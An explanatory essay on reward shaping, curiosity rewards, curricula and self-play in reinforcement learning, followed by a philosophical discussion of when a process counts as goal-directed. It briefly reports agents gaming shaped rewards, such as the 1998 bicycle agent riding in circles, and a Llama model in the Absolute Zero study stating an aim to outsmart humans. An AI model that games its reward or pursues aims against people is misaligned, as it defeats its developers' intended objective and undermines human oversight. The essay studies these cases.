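Developers often add rewards for intermediate progress, which is called reward shaping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts how this went wrong in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, in which an agent on a simulated bicycle earned rewards for progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles and collect these rewards repeatedly instead of reaching the goal.

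Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping in 1999 that avoids this. They give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. This potential belongs to the states of the environment, whereas the potential of an update is a function of the model's parameters.

Suppose an agent starts two steps from a goal, γ is 0.9, and Φ is minus the distance to the goal. The table compares the total discounted bonus based on Φ with the total from a naive rule that gives 1 point for each step closer and subtracts nothing for steps back.

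| Behaviour | Naive bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 1.90 | 2 |
| One step forward, one back, then to the goal | 2.54 | 2 |
| Forward and back forever | 5.26 | 2 |

If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, going straight there under the naive rule yields a total reward of 2.80, much less than going back and forth forever. With the potential-based bonus, going straight to the goal is best.

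The potential-based total is always the same because the sum telescopes. Each step adds the potential of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts it again. After T steps, all that remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which doesn't depend on what the agent did. Shaping therefore changes every policy's expected return by the same constant, so the set of optimal policies stays the same. The exact policy gradient doesn't change either, so for a policy gradient learner any benefit must come from better estimates of that gradient.

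Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential can also change during training. The bonus is then γΦ_{k+1}(s′) − Φ_k(s), where k counts the steps. Each step subtracts exactly what the previous step added, so the terms still cancel and the ranking of policies stays fixed even if the reward changes at every step. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving a potential throughout training.

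Bahrpeyma is more cautious, arguing that the guarantee for the original task doesn't automatically extend to potentials that depend on the learner's own value estimates or policy. The proofs have other limits. If an episode can end in states with different nonzero potentials, the bonus favours some endings over others. The cancellation also fails if a learner reuses stored experience and updates the potential of the state it reached but not of the state it left.

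The proofs also don't show that shaping speeds up learning, or that a neural network will find an optimal policy. In theory, adding a constant to every potential should make no difference, but according to Bahrpeyma, Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that it measurably improved results with neural networks.

### OpenAI Five's team reward

Berner and colleagues based OpenAI Five's shaped reward only loosely on potentials and acknowledge that the guarantees don't apply. For example, each of the team's five characters earned reward for gaining gold and kept that reward after spending or losing the gold. With a potential based on gold, the character would have lost the reward along with the gold. In a small test with some of the shaping switched off, the program still learned to beat a scripted opponent consistently, but needed far more experience.

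The developers also changed how teammates shared rewards. If a hero's own reward is ρ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero received

(1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄,

where τ is a number that the developers called team spirit. Suppose one hero earns 5 and the other four earn nothing. With τ = 0.3, the first hero receives 3.8 and each teammate 0.3. With τ = 1, each receives 1. The team's total is 5 in both cases.

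Although the total doesn't depend on τ, the update does, because it credits each hero's actions only with the rewards that hero receives. With τ = 1, the update follows the policy gradient of the team's average reward, apart from the approximations in PPO. With a lower τ, it ignores part of each hero's effect on its teammates' rewards, as happens when players in a game update separately.

Berner and colleagues said they ultimately cared about the reward at τ = 1, but they started at τ = 0.3 because a hero's early learning signal is less noisy when it depends mostly on that hero's own actions. They raised τ to 1 during the main run. In the later run from scratch, τ had reached only 0.8 when the agent matched the original agent's skill, so it reached that level without ever training on the τ = 1 reward.

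### A reward for surprise

Some games give so few rewards that an agent acting at random almost never finds one. Developers can add a curiosity reward for reaching unfamiliar states. One way is to train a second network, the predictor, to forecast what the agent will observe next. The agent then gets a reward when the forecast is wrong. As the predictor learns about a state, the reward for visiting it shrinks.

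The predictor is therefore a second learner whose objective opposes the agent's. It learns to reduce its errors on the states the agent visits, while the agent learns to reach states where those errors are high. Letcher and colleagues list curiosity among methods that have no single objective and amount to games between parts of a system.

Suppose the predictor's error is 1 in room A and 0.8 in room B, each visit cuts that room's error by 10%, and the agent always visits the room with the larger error. It visits A three times, moves to B, and then alternates between them. The room with the larger error keeps changing, but both errors shrink towards zero, so this example doesn't have lasting rotational dynamics. In a real network, learning about one room can raise the error in another, so the total error doesn't have to fall at every step.

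Some prediction errors never shrink. If the agent watches coin flips, scored as 0 or 1, the best forecast is 0.5, which always gives a squared error of 0.25. An agent rewarded for prediction errors could therefore watch coin flips forever. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television showing static.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by giving the predictor a different task. A network with random, frozen parameters turns each observation into a list of numbers, and the predictor learns to reproduce them. The frozen network always gives the same output for the same observation, so nothing unpredictable is left to attract the agent.

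On Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, the method's average score was 8,152, compared with 2,497 for PPO without a curiosity reward and 4,753 for an average human. A version that rewarded errors in predicting the next observation scored only 400. That version's agent went back and forth between two rooms because the game sometimes repeated its last action at random, which made it impossible to predict which room it would end up in. The new method also did much better than plain PPO on two of five other games, but in Pitfall! no method found any positive reward.

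The curiosity reward seems to keep influencing the agent alongside the game's score, although Burda and colleagues describe this reward as disappearing over time. Once their agent had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it kept doing dangerous things, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. They suggest that such situations remain rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach. They also divide the curiosity reward by a running estimate of its typical size, which partly offsets its decline.

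Curiosity rewards can therefore change which policy is best. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a way to convert them into potential-based rewards in episodic tasks. A related method gives the agent its usual bonuses but subtracts them all by the end of the episode, which protects the original objective but can remove the bonuses' benefit. Bahrpeyma reports that on Montezuma's Revenge, earlier corrections of this kind did no better than exploration without them.

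### Changing the tasks

In a curriculum, developers change the tasks instead of the reward, usually from easy to hard. If J₁ is the expected return on easy tasks and J₂ the return on hard ones, the objective in force is

w·J₁ + (1 − w)·J₂,

and the developers lower w as training goes on. If one policy is best at both kinds of task, it is the optimum at every stage. Even then, the order can affect whether training finds it, as in the example with two valleys.

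Developers may also adjust the schedule to the agent's performance. OpenAI Five originally used a script to decide when a dead hero should buy its way back into the game. When Berner and colleagues gave the network this decision all at once, it chose badly at first and then adapted its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused the action. They preferred to introduce such changes gradually, raising the share of games with the change from 0% to 100%. If the agent's rating fell during the transition, they went back and tried again more slowly.

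### A model that writes its own exercises

The model being trained can also choose its own tasks. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) train one language model both to propose programming exercises and to solve them. An exercise consists of a program, an input and an output, one of which is hidden from the solver. A computer runs the program to check the answer, so nobody has to write exercises or solutions.

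The solver earns 1 for a right answer. The proposer earns nothing if the solver succeeds on every attempt or none, and otherwise earns 1 minus the success rate. (Both roles also have penalties for faulty responses, which the following calculation ignores.) If the solver has a chance q of success on each of n attempts, the proposer's average reward is

(1 − q) − (1 − q)ⁿ.

When the solver gets eight attempts at each exercise, the proposer's expected reward is highest, at 0.65, for exercises that the solver gets right about 26% of the time. If practice raises that rate to 60%, the same exercise earns only 0.40, so the proposer has to find a harder one.

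Zhao and colleagues write their objective as the proposer's reward plus a weight times the solver's reward. With equal weights, the sum is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which depends only on q, the rate at which the model solves its own exercises. A model that writes trivial exercises and solves half of them scores the same as one that writes very difficult exercises and solves half of them. The sum is therefore a poor measure of skill, as is a player's score against itself.

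The full gradient of this sum would also include a term that pushes the solver towards failing, because the proposer's reward is higher when the solver sometimes fails. The actual updates leave this term out because they treat each reward as a constant. The objective also changes as the collection of past exercises grows, since the proposer's prompts include exercises from it.

Scores on outside tests are better evidence of progress. A 7-billion-parameter coding model improved its combined average on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. This was 1.8 points above the best earlier model in the comparison, which had trained on human-selected problems. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

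It is less clear how much the proposer's reward contributed. A general 7-billion-parameter model that started at 39.8 reached 46.8 with both roles trained and 45.4 with only the solver trained. Most of the gain therefore didn't require training the proposer. However, the same network wrote the exercises in both cases, so training it as a solver could still have changed the exercises.

The smallest model, however, stopped improving on tasks like those it had trained on, and the general model's score on one coding test fell by 1.9 points. A Llama model also occasionally produced worrying reasoning, including a stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Running code to check answers doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't check the reasoning that precedes them. Zhao and colleagues conclude that such systems still need human oversight even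 if people no longer choose the tasks.

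## Does a Lyapunov function or an attractor make a process goal-directed?

A Lyapunov function or an attractor does not by itself make a process goal-directed. A ball released in a bowl loses energy to friction and comes to rest at the bottom. Its energy is a Lyapunov function, and the bottom is an attractor, meaning that every path that starts near enough converges to it. Few people would say that the ball has the goal of reaching the bottom, which is a problem for any attempt to define goals by behaviour alone.

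### Goals defined by behaviour

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow called an object's behaviour goal-directed if it was guided by negative feedback, meaning that the object keeps correcting its course according to its remaining distance from the goal, as a homing torpedo does. They applied this only to active behaviour, in which the object supplies the energy for its own movement. That excludes the ball, which otherwise seems to qualify because the slope pushes it back harder the further it is from the bottom. But a motorised marble that always drove downhill would count as goal-directed even if it followed the same path as the ball.

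Later accounts were based on how a system responds to varied circumstances. Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), considered a gun that tracks an aircraft. If the aircraft had flown differently, the gun would have turned by the amount needed to hit it. The goal is the result that all these pairs of circumstance and response would produce, in this case a hit. Richard Braithwaite, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), emphasised plasticity, the ability to reach the same end by different routes. Ernest Nagel combined plasticity with persistence, the tendency to keep heading for an end by compensating for disturbances.

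The ball has both properties, because it reaches the bottom from any side and returns after a push. To exclude it, Sommerhoff and Nagel required the disturbance and the response to be independent variables. In a heated house, the room temperature and the furnace's output can vary separately, and only the thermostat connects them. For the ball, physical law fixes the restoring force once the displacement is given.

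Whether a process meets this condition depends on which parts we allow to change. A shallower bowl would produce a weaker force at the same displacement, so force and displacement can vary separately if we may change the bowl. In a house with a working thermostat, the temperature determines the furnace's output, so those two can't vary separately if we hold the thermostat fixed.

Alex Flint's 2020 essay *The ground of optimization* drops the independence condition and counts the ball as an optimizing system. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from anywhere in a wide basin of attraction to a much smaller set of target configurations, and continues to do so despite disturbances. The ball is a weak example. It recovers from changes in position and speed, but a barrier would stop it. If a robot stands by to lift the ball over barriers, the ball and robot together recover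 from more kinds of disturbance than the ball alone, so the two systems differ in degree. A capped water bottle isn't an optimizing system, because water that has escaped doesn't go back in.

Flint's main example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². The program can still find the answer if someone overwrites x while it is running. Flint takes the basin of attraction to be every number that the computer can represent, but it is smaller than that. The function has a second minimum at −√2, so overwriting x with −1 makes the program settle at about −1.414. With the essay's step size of 0.001, overwriting x with 30 makes x diverge.

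Flint treats goal-directed agents as a smaller class within optimizing systems. A tree is an optimizing system because it grows back after someone cuts off a branch, but Flint doesn't count it as a goal-directed agent. So being an optimizing system is at most a necessary condition for having a goal.

### Turning a spiral into a descent

The problem is worse mathematically, because a Lyapunov function requires so little. The damped rotation with update direction (−x − y, x − y) has no potential under the ordinary way of measuring distance, although x² + y² always falls. But *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* (Bárta, Chill and Fašangová, 2012) proves that, except at rest points, any continuous-time process with a smooth strict Lyapunov function is steepest descent on that function for some metric, or way of measuring small steps at each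 point.

For example, take E = ½(x² + y²) at the point (1, 0), where the spiral moves in the direction (−1, 1). Suppose the squared length of a small step (a, b) is 1.5a² + ab + 0.5b² instead of a² + b². The step (−1, 1) then has length 1 and lowers E at a rate of 1 per unit of length. The step (−1, 0), straight towards the centre, has length 1.22 and lowers E at a rate of 0.82. Under this metric, the spiral's direction at (1, 0) is the direction of steepest descent.

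Bárta shows in *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* that there are many such metrics. But none of them extends smoothly to the centre of the spiral if the Lyapunov function is twice differentiable, because near a rest point, steepest descent under a smooth metric can stretch or shrink displacements but can't turn them in a spiral. We can therefore rewrite the process as steepest descent everywhere except at the target, the centre of the spiral.

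The theorem also covers the ball. Let x be its position and v its velocity, and suppose v changes at the rate −2x − 2v. Twice its energy is 2x² + v². This falls at the rate 4v², so it stops falling for an instant whenever the ball turns round. If we add xv, the sum 2x² + v² + xv falls at the rate 2x² + 2xv + 3v², which is positive unless x and v are both zero. Bárta uses an equivalent example.

McLachlan, Quispel and Robidoux (1998), in *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems*, keep ordinary distance and put the rotation in a matrix instead. Under mild conditions, they write the process as

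rate of change = L·∇V,

where V is the conserved or falling quantity and L is a matrix that may vary from place to place. If V = ½(x² + y²), the damped rotation has an L with rows (−1, −1) and (1, −1). The diagonal entries pull the point inward and the other two turn it. For pure rotation, the diagonal entries are 0, so V stays constant. For ordinary gradient descent, the other two are 0. A process can therefore move gradually from circling to descending as friction increases.

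### Is every improvement a descent?

*Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* (Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov, 2024) applies the same idea to learning. It shows that any continuous-time learning rule that steadily lowers a loss can be written as natural gradient descent, which is steepest descent under a chosen metric. The result also holds for rules that update in discrete steps, if the loss is smooth and the steps are small enough.

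They also measure how much distortion is needed. If ψ is the angle between the update and ordinary steepest descent, then even under the least distorted metric, a step in one direction has a squared length

(1 + |sin ψ|)/(1 − |sin ψ|)

times that of an equally long step in another. This ratio is 1 for ordinary gradient descent and 5.8 for the damped rotation above. With a tenth of the friction it is about 400, and for pure rotation it is infinite. The ratio says more than the bare fact that a metric exists, because it shows how far a process is from descending the function in the ordinary sense.

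The loss may even rise temporarily, as long as it is lower at the end of every window of some fixed length than at the beginning. In that case, Shoji and colleagues use the average loss over the coming window, which falls continuously. But that average depends on the steps the rule is about to take, so the rule helps determine the function it supposedly descends.

The result extends to losses that change over time if time is treated as an extra parameter. A loss can then count as improving even if it falls only because developers are lowering the weight on one of its terms, while the parameters move in a direction that raises it. Improvement in this sense is not enough to show that the learning rule is goal-directed.

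### A falling function for every process

These results assume that a Lyapunov function is given. In 1978, Charles Conley published a theorem that every continuous process on a compact space, such as a closed disc, has one that falls everywhere outside a set of points called the chain-recurrent set. Milionis and colleagues used the theorem to prove that for some games, every learning rule of a certain kind fails.

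A point belongs to this set if, for every distance ε > 0 and every time T, we can return to it in a finite number of steps, each of which follows the process for at least T and then jumps by at most ε. Milionis and colleagues compare the jumps to rounding errors chosen by an adversary who wants to convince us that we are on a cycle.

Rest points and closed loops are chain recurrent, but other points can be too. Suppose a bead moves clockwise around a hoop and slows as it nears the top, approaching it from every starting point without ever reaching it. A tiny jump past the top would start another lap, so every point on the hoop is chain recurrent. A strict Lyapunov function would have to decrease all the way around the hoop, which no continuous function can do because it must return to its starting value. A process can therefore approach a single rest point from everywhere without having a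 strict Lyapunov function.

*The Fundamental Theorem of Dynamical Systems* (Lewis, 2025) presents chain recurrence as a general way to separate a system's steady and temporary behaviour. Conley's Lyapunov function is constant on each connected piece of the chain-recurrent set and has a different value on each piece. It falls everywhere else, so every process on a compact space decreases such a function outside its chain-recurrent set.

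If having such a function were enough for having a goal, goals would be very common. The functions also aren't unique. Giesl, Hafstein and Suhr (2022), in *Existence of Complete Lyapunov Functions with Prescribed Orbital Derivative*, prove that for smooth processes we can choose in advance how fast the function falls at each point of any compact region outside the chain-recurrent set. For the damped rotation, one such function could fall ten times as fast on the left side of a ring around the centre as on the right. That rate wouldn't measure progress towards anything, since we chose it.

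The criterion does exclude some processes, such as pure rotation on a disc. Every point lies either on a circle around the centre or at the centre itself, and small jumps connect neighbouring circles. The whole disc is therefore one connected chain-recurrent set, and Conley's function is constant on it. This makes the size of the chain-recurrent set more informative than the existence of the function.

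### Three test cases

The accounts disagree most about pure rotation. If x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x, then x accelerates towards zero in proportion to its distance from zero, which looks like negative feedback with no damping. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared a machine that overshoots because its feedback is undamped to a patient whose hand swings back and forth while carrying a glass to the mouth. The patient clearly has a goal but fails to reach it smoothly, so on their account a process that circles forever may still be goal-directed.

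Pure rotation does not qualify under Flint's account because a push moves the point to a different circle, and nothing brings it back. It also lacks persistence for the same reason.

Damped rotation passes every test that requires only recovery. Whether it also meets Nagel's independence condition depends on the physical system. A programmer can change how a program responds to a given error, but water spiralling down a drain has no separate response that could be changed.

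The third case is gradient descent on f(x) = (x² − 1)² + 0.3x, which has a better valley at −1.04, a worse one at 0.96 and a ridge at 0.075. If the process is at the bottom of the better valley, it recovers from any push to the right of less than about 1.1, but a larger push sends it to the worse valley. We can say that its target set contains both valleys, or that each valley is a target with its own basin. The ridge is also a rest point, but the process moves away from it after any small push, so we can't tell which rest points are targets just from knowing that f is a strict Lyapunov function.

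| Account | Ball in a bowl | Pure rotation | Damped rotation | Double well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback | No, since gravity supplies the energy | Arguably, as undamped feedback | Yes, if active | Yes, if active |
| Plasticity, persistence and independence | No, since it lacks independence | No | Yes, if the response is independent | Yes, within each basin, if the response is independent |
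| Flint's optimizing system | Yes, weakly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Strict Lyapunov function | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

### Choosing the function in advance

One repair is to require that someone can specify the function without first watching where the process goes, which excludes functions made to fit the path. For example, let h equal f to the left of the ridge, and let every point to the right be three times as far below the ridge top on h as on f. The right-hand valley is then at −1.14, lower than the left-hand valley at −0.305. Descent on f also lowers h from every starting point except the rest points, yet h ranks the valleys in the opposite order. We therefore can't tell from the routes alone which valley is better. We can tell from the speeds, but only if we have already decided how to measure distance.

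If the developers wrote f into the program, this requirement gives a good reason to call f the objective and not h. But it doesn't exclude the ball, since a physicist can write down its energy before anyone releases it. It is also hard to apply to natural cases such as a tree, for which nobody specified a function. The requirement helps to identify an objective once we have some other reason to think there is one.

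### Explaining recovery

A stronger fix is to require that the function explain why the process recovers. We can test this by changing the function. If a programmer changes the 2 in Flint's program to a 3, the program finds the square root of three instead, and still recovers from disturbances along the way. Flint calls a system retargetable when a microscopic change is enough to give it a new target. The ball isn't retargetable, because moving the bottom means reshaping the bowl. A tree is an intermediate case, because giving it differently shaped leaves would mean changing the DNA in all its cells.

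Retargetability without recovery isn't enough to make a process goal-directed. Two players with losses x(y − b) and −(x − a)y circle the point (a, b), so changing a and b moves the centre, but the players never approach it. A system with both properties is a much better candidate for having a goal than the ball. The best objection to requiring retargetability is that a goal may be hard to change. A robot whose target is built into its wiring might pursue it as effectively as one whose target is stored in memory.

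It is also unclear which function explains the motion. In the damped game, neither player computes x² + y². Each follows the gradient of its own loss, and the friction terms in those losses produce the inward motion. The program has no single place where someone could edit x² + y² to move the target. In the double well, by contrast, the program uses the slope of f at every step. A demanding version of this repair would therefore count gradient descent as goal-directed but not damped rotation, although both have strict Lyapunov functions.

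A defender of the Lyapunov function could reply that a quantity can explain a process without appearing in its mechanism. Energy explains why a ball can't roll higher than its starting point, even though nothing in the ball computes energy. This is a good point about explanation, but if such an explanation were enough to make a process goal-directed, the ball would be goal-directed too.

### Selection for an effect

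Another repair is to consider why the process exists. Larry Wright proposed in *Teleological Explanations* (1976) that a thing does B for the sake of G if B tends to bring about G and B occurs because it tends to bring about G. The ball fails the second condition, because it rolls under gravity whether or not the slope leads to a stable resting place. Gradient descent in a training program meets both conditions, because developers use it for its tendency to lower the loss. Damped updates also meet them if developers kept them because they make learners settle. Water that follows the same equations down a drain fails the second condition, as the ball does.

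This repair agrees with most people about which processes have goals, but it makes goals depend on history. Suppose a random process produced a program identical to one that a developer wrote to find square roots. The two programs would recover from the same disturbances, yet only the developer's would have a goal. Someone who wants to predict what a program will do may find this distinction useless.

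Flint makes the related point that natural selection may explain how the tree came to exist but doesn't drive this particular tree's growth towards its full size. A supporter of Wright could answer that selection explains why the tree has the machinery that makes it grow, and that this is what a goal is supposed to explain.

A selection criterion can also count too many processes as goal-directed. In 1976, Christopher Boorse objected to Wright with the case of a hose that leaks gas and knocks out the scientist who would have repaired it. The leak continues because it knocks the scientist out, but that isn't its purpose. A defender of the criterion can exclude the hose by requiring repeated selection among alternatives. This requirement may also exclude a new algorithm that a developer has written only once, unless the developer's reasoning counts as selection.

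### A cycle as the target

In all of these tests, the target is a state where the process stops. But a heartbeat is a cycle, and so is the swing of a clock's pendulum, which returns to its usual width after a small push. Rosenblueth and colleagues argued that a clock's behaviour isn't purposeful because a clock doesn't move towards a final condition. On Flint's definition, however, the states along a cycle could form a target set.

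*The ground of optimization* treats satellites inconsistently. It first says that a satellite in orbit is not an optimizing system, because a push moves it to a new orbit. Later it uses a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop that forms a target set. The first claim is right for an ordinary satellite, because its orbit does not attract nearby paths as a limit cycle must.

A process has a stable limit cycle if its angle around the origin changes at a constant rate and its distance r from the origin changes at the rate r(1 − r²). It approaches the circle r = 1 from every starting point except the origin, and the function (r² − 1)² falls on the way. The function stays constant while the process moves along the circle, so it isn't a strict Lyapunov function, but in Conley's theorem the circle counts as one piece of the chain-recurrent set.

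It seems reasonable to allow such a cycle as a target, since otherwise we would have to exclude a heart that recovers its rhythm. But the target is then the whole cycle, not the point at its centre. If two learners had a stable cycle around a Nash equilibrium, their recovery from disturbances would be evidence that the joint process tends towards cycling, and evidence against the claim that it tends towards equilibrium.

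Pure rotation still fails, because none of its circles attracts points from the others. The learner and adversary with the loss θd are a mixed case. A pair (θ, d) that starts outside the circle of radius 1 eventually joins it, but a pair inside that is pushed from one circle to another stays on the new one. Under Flint's definition, the whole disc would be the target set, since the pair returns to the disc after being pushed outside it. Reaching this target guarantees only that the worst-case loss |θ| is at most 1.

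## Can the players have goals when the joint process has none?

Players can have goals in at least two senses, even while their joint process cycles. Every update to a player can work in its favour, and its trained policy can play as if it were trying to win.

People attribute goals to a player's update rule, to its policy and to the joint process. The update rule changes the player's parameters, for example by following the gradient of its loss. The policy is the strategy that those parameters produce at a given moment. The joint process is all the players' parameters changing together. When developers freeze a copy of a StarCraft II agent, its update rule stops running, but its policy still gathers resources, builds an army and attacks. In pure rotation, the joint process doesn't tend towards any particular state, yet each player's update rule still responds to that player's own loss.

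### What each player gains in a lap

In the xy game, player 1 has the loss xy and player 2 has the loss −xy. With very small steps, x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x. Player 1's moves therefore change xy at the rate −y², and player 2's moves change it at the rate x², so neither player's moves raise that player's own loss. Similarly, in any differentiable game, if the other players stay still, a player following its own gradient lowers its loss at a rate equal to the gradient's squared length.

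The table follows player 1's loss over half a lap, starting from (1, 0).

| Part of the lap | Change from player 1's moves | Change from player 2's moves | Player 1's loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First eighth | −0.143 | +0.643 | 0.5 |
| Second eighth | −0.643 | +0.143 | 0 |
| Third eighth | −0.643 | +0.143 | −0.5 |
| Fourth eighth | −0.143 | +0.643 | 0 |

The second half of the lap repeats these numbers. Over a full lap, player 1's own moves lower its loss by 3.14 and player 2's moves raise it by the same amount. Each player's average payoff is zero, which is what both would get by staying at the equilibrium.

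Player 1's gains are real. If it stayed at x = 1 while player 2 kept learning, its loss would reach 3.14 in the time half a lap takes, and keep rising. But player 1's moves also cause some of the moves against it. After a quarter of a lap, the players are at (0, 1). If player 1 stopped there, player 2 would stop too, since y changes at the rate x, and the loss would stay at 0. Player 1 instead keeps lowering x, which helps it briefly but also means that player 2 gains by lowering y. The table credits each change to the player who moved, so it doesn't show this effect.

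The main exploiters in the AlphaStar league similarly became less successful as the main agents learned to resist them.

### Winning as a standing goal

On one view, each player has the goal of winning throughout, and only its circumstances change. A chess player who prepares a new opening for a new opponent hasn't changed goals. Each player's loss is a fixed function of everyone's parameters, which gives this view some support. Letcher and colleagues include in their definition of a differentiable game that each player "aims to minimize its loss". The view also explains why player 1 lowers x when y is positive and raises it when y is negative, since both moves lower the same loss.

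A league with one main agent and one exploiter is a good test case. The main agent trains against everyone, while the exploiter earns rewards only for beating the main agent. If both get +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, then on this view they have the same goal and differ only in their opponents. This is plausible for the update rule, because the exploiter's rule would train a main agent if the developers gave it a main agent's opponents.

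"Winning" doesn't rank strategies until we say who the opponents are. Suppose a surprise attack beats the main agent 80% of the time and each of 20 other players 10% of the time, while steady play beats the main agent 30% of the time and each of the others 60%. The attack is better for an exploiter that plays only the main agent. For a player that meets all 21 opponents equally often, steady play wins 59% of games and the attack only 13%. The league in DeepMind's blog post *AlphaStar* (2019) accordingly gives its agents different goals. The post describes main agents as ones "whose goal is to win versus everyone", and exploiters as helping a main agent by exposing its flaws.

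That account of the exploiters describes the developers' purpose better than it describes the exploiters' training. An exploiter gets the same reward for a win whether or not the main agent learns anything from the loss. If the main agent learns, the exploiter's win rate falls.

### A goal that changes with the opponent

The alternative is to define a player's goal as doing well against its current opponents. This is closer to what the update rule computes. It also explains why agents trained by plain self-play forget how to beat opponents they no longer meet, since their updates don't reward them for it.

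On this view, the exploiter and the main agent have different goals, as they seem to. But if the exploiter's goal is to beat the main agent as defined by its exact current parameters, that goal changes with every update to the main agent, even if the exploiter stays the same.

The phrase "beat the champion" is similarly ambiguous. A boxer may want to beat whoever holds the title, or one particular person who happens to hold it. We can tell which by what the boxer does when the title changes hands. If developers replace the main agent overnight, the exploiter's update rule starts improving its play against the replacement, so the rule's target is whoever fills the role. A frozen copy of the exploiter, however, keeps using the attack that worked against the old main agent.

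Defining the goal by role makes it stable, but it also removes most of the disagreement with the standing-goal view. On both views, the update rule has one lasting goal, provided that "winning" includes a rule for choosing opponents.

### Reading goals from behaviour

We can instead judge whether a player has goals from its policy, using Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. Taking this stance towards a system means treating it as having beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do what would be rational given them. On Dennett's account, if this reliably predicts the system's behaviour, the system has beliefs and desires in the sense that matters, regardless of how it came to behave that way.

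The best argument for this view is that the policy is what plays the game. An opponent who wants to know whether a frozen agent will defend its base does not need the history of its losses. The view also gives a simple answer to this section's question, because a policy can be predictable in this way even if the joint process that produced it was cycling.

One policy can support several interpretations of its goal. While the exploiter plays only the main agent, "it is trying to win" and "it is trying to carry out its surprise attack" may predict the same moves. We could separate them with an opponent that has strong early defences but would lose a long game. A policy that tries to win should give up the attack and play a long game, while one that only tries to attack will attack and lose. The difference matters for the adversary that beat KataGo. It lost to amateurs, so "it is trying to win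 at Go" would have predicted its play badly against anyone other than KataGo.

The biologist Andy Gardner argues in *The agent concept is a scientific tool* (2019) that treating something as an agent is justified if it helps scientists form and test predictions. When a white blood cell swallows a bacterium, we can regard the cell as an agent or as part of a larger agent, the body. Gardner considers the two accounts equally valid if they make the same predictions. By that standard, the two interpretations of the exploiter are equally good until it plays a new opponent. Anyone who plans to use the policy outside its training games therefore needs the further test.

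### One network on both sides

In plain self-play, a single network chooses the moves for both sides. One could argue that it is on neither side, and so can't have the goal of winning. Whenever it wins it also loses, so its average score against itself is always zero. This argument doesn't apply to the exploiter, which is a separate network from its opponent, but it does apply to a main agent playing against its own latest version.

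The argument is right about the network as a whole, but the policy's input also includes which side it is playing. A person playing chess alone can look for White's best move and then for Black's. A self-play network can likewise choose moves that help whichever side it is playing.

According to the philosopher Samir Okasha, we can treat an organism as an agent only if its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its fitness. Okasha calls this condition unity of purpose, as Wilson explains in *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, a review of Okasha's 2018 book of the same name. Genes that spread at the organism's expense break this unity. A self-play network has unity of purpose within each side of a game but not across both. It therefore makes sense to attribute the goal of winning to the network in one role, but much less sense to attribute it to the parameters that play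 both. The same applies to the language model that Liu and colleagues trained as both attacker and defender.

Wilson reasonably objects that unity comes in degrees, since people have conflicting aims and we still regard them as agents. But the conflict between the players is as large as it can be, because whatever one gains, the other loses.

### The same dispute about natural selection

Biologists and philosophers have long argued about whether natural selection maximises anything. Their main difficulty also arises in self-play. Under frequency-dependent selection, an organism's fitness depends on how common each type is in the population, so the standard of success changes as the population evolves.

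Suppose an asexual population has generous and selfish members, and q is the share that are generous. Generous members have an average of 1 + 2q offspring (their fitness) and selfish ones 2 + 2q, because everyone benefits from generous neighbours but being generous means having one fewer offspring. At q = 0.5, the two fitnesses are 2 and 3, with a mean of 2.5, so only 40% of the next generation is generous. If the two fitnesses had stayed at 2 and 3, the mean would have risen to 2.6. But with fewer generous neighbours, they fall to 1.8 and 2.8, and the mean drops to 2.4.

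Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, published in 1930, describes the rise from 2.5 to 2.6. On the modern reading, which Birch sets out in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, the theorem gives only a partial change in mean fitness, equal to the additive genetic variance in fitness divided by mean fitness. In the example, that is 0.25/2.5, or 0.1. A variance can't be negative, so the partial change can't be either, even when mean fitness falls. Similarly, player 1's moves in the xy game always improve its position if nothing else changes.

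It is disputed whether this partial change is the effect of natural selection. Grafen's *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* defends Fisher's idea as a robust and simple intuition. Birch replies that selection changes how common each type is, which changes the fitnesses. On this view, the later drop of 0.2 in the example is also an effect of selection. Birch's point seems right, and it also explains why the table for the xy game doesn't fully describe what player 1's moves achieve.

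### Individuals that do their best

Even if mean fitness isn't maximised, each organism might still be doing as well as it can given what the others do. *Fitness Maximization* (Birch, 2017) distinguishes four claims about maximisation. They differ in whether they concern the population or the individual, and whether they concern equilibrium or the direction of change. None of the four entails any other.

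In the Hawk–Dove game, two animals compete for a resource worth V. A hawk takes all of it from a dove, and two doves share it equally. When two hawks fight, the winner gets V and the loser loses C. If V = 1 and C = 4, the stable population has 25% hawks, and both types earn 0.375 on average. No animal could do better by switching, yet in a population of only doves, each would earn 0.5. Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, discusses an Australian finch with aggressive red-headed and milder black-headed types in roughly this ratio. He argues that a trait can be an adaptation if it is a best response to the rest of the population. This is the opponent-relative view of goals, which works well when the population reaches a stable mix.

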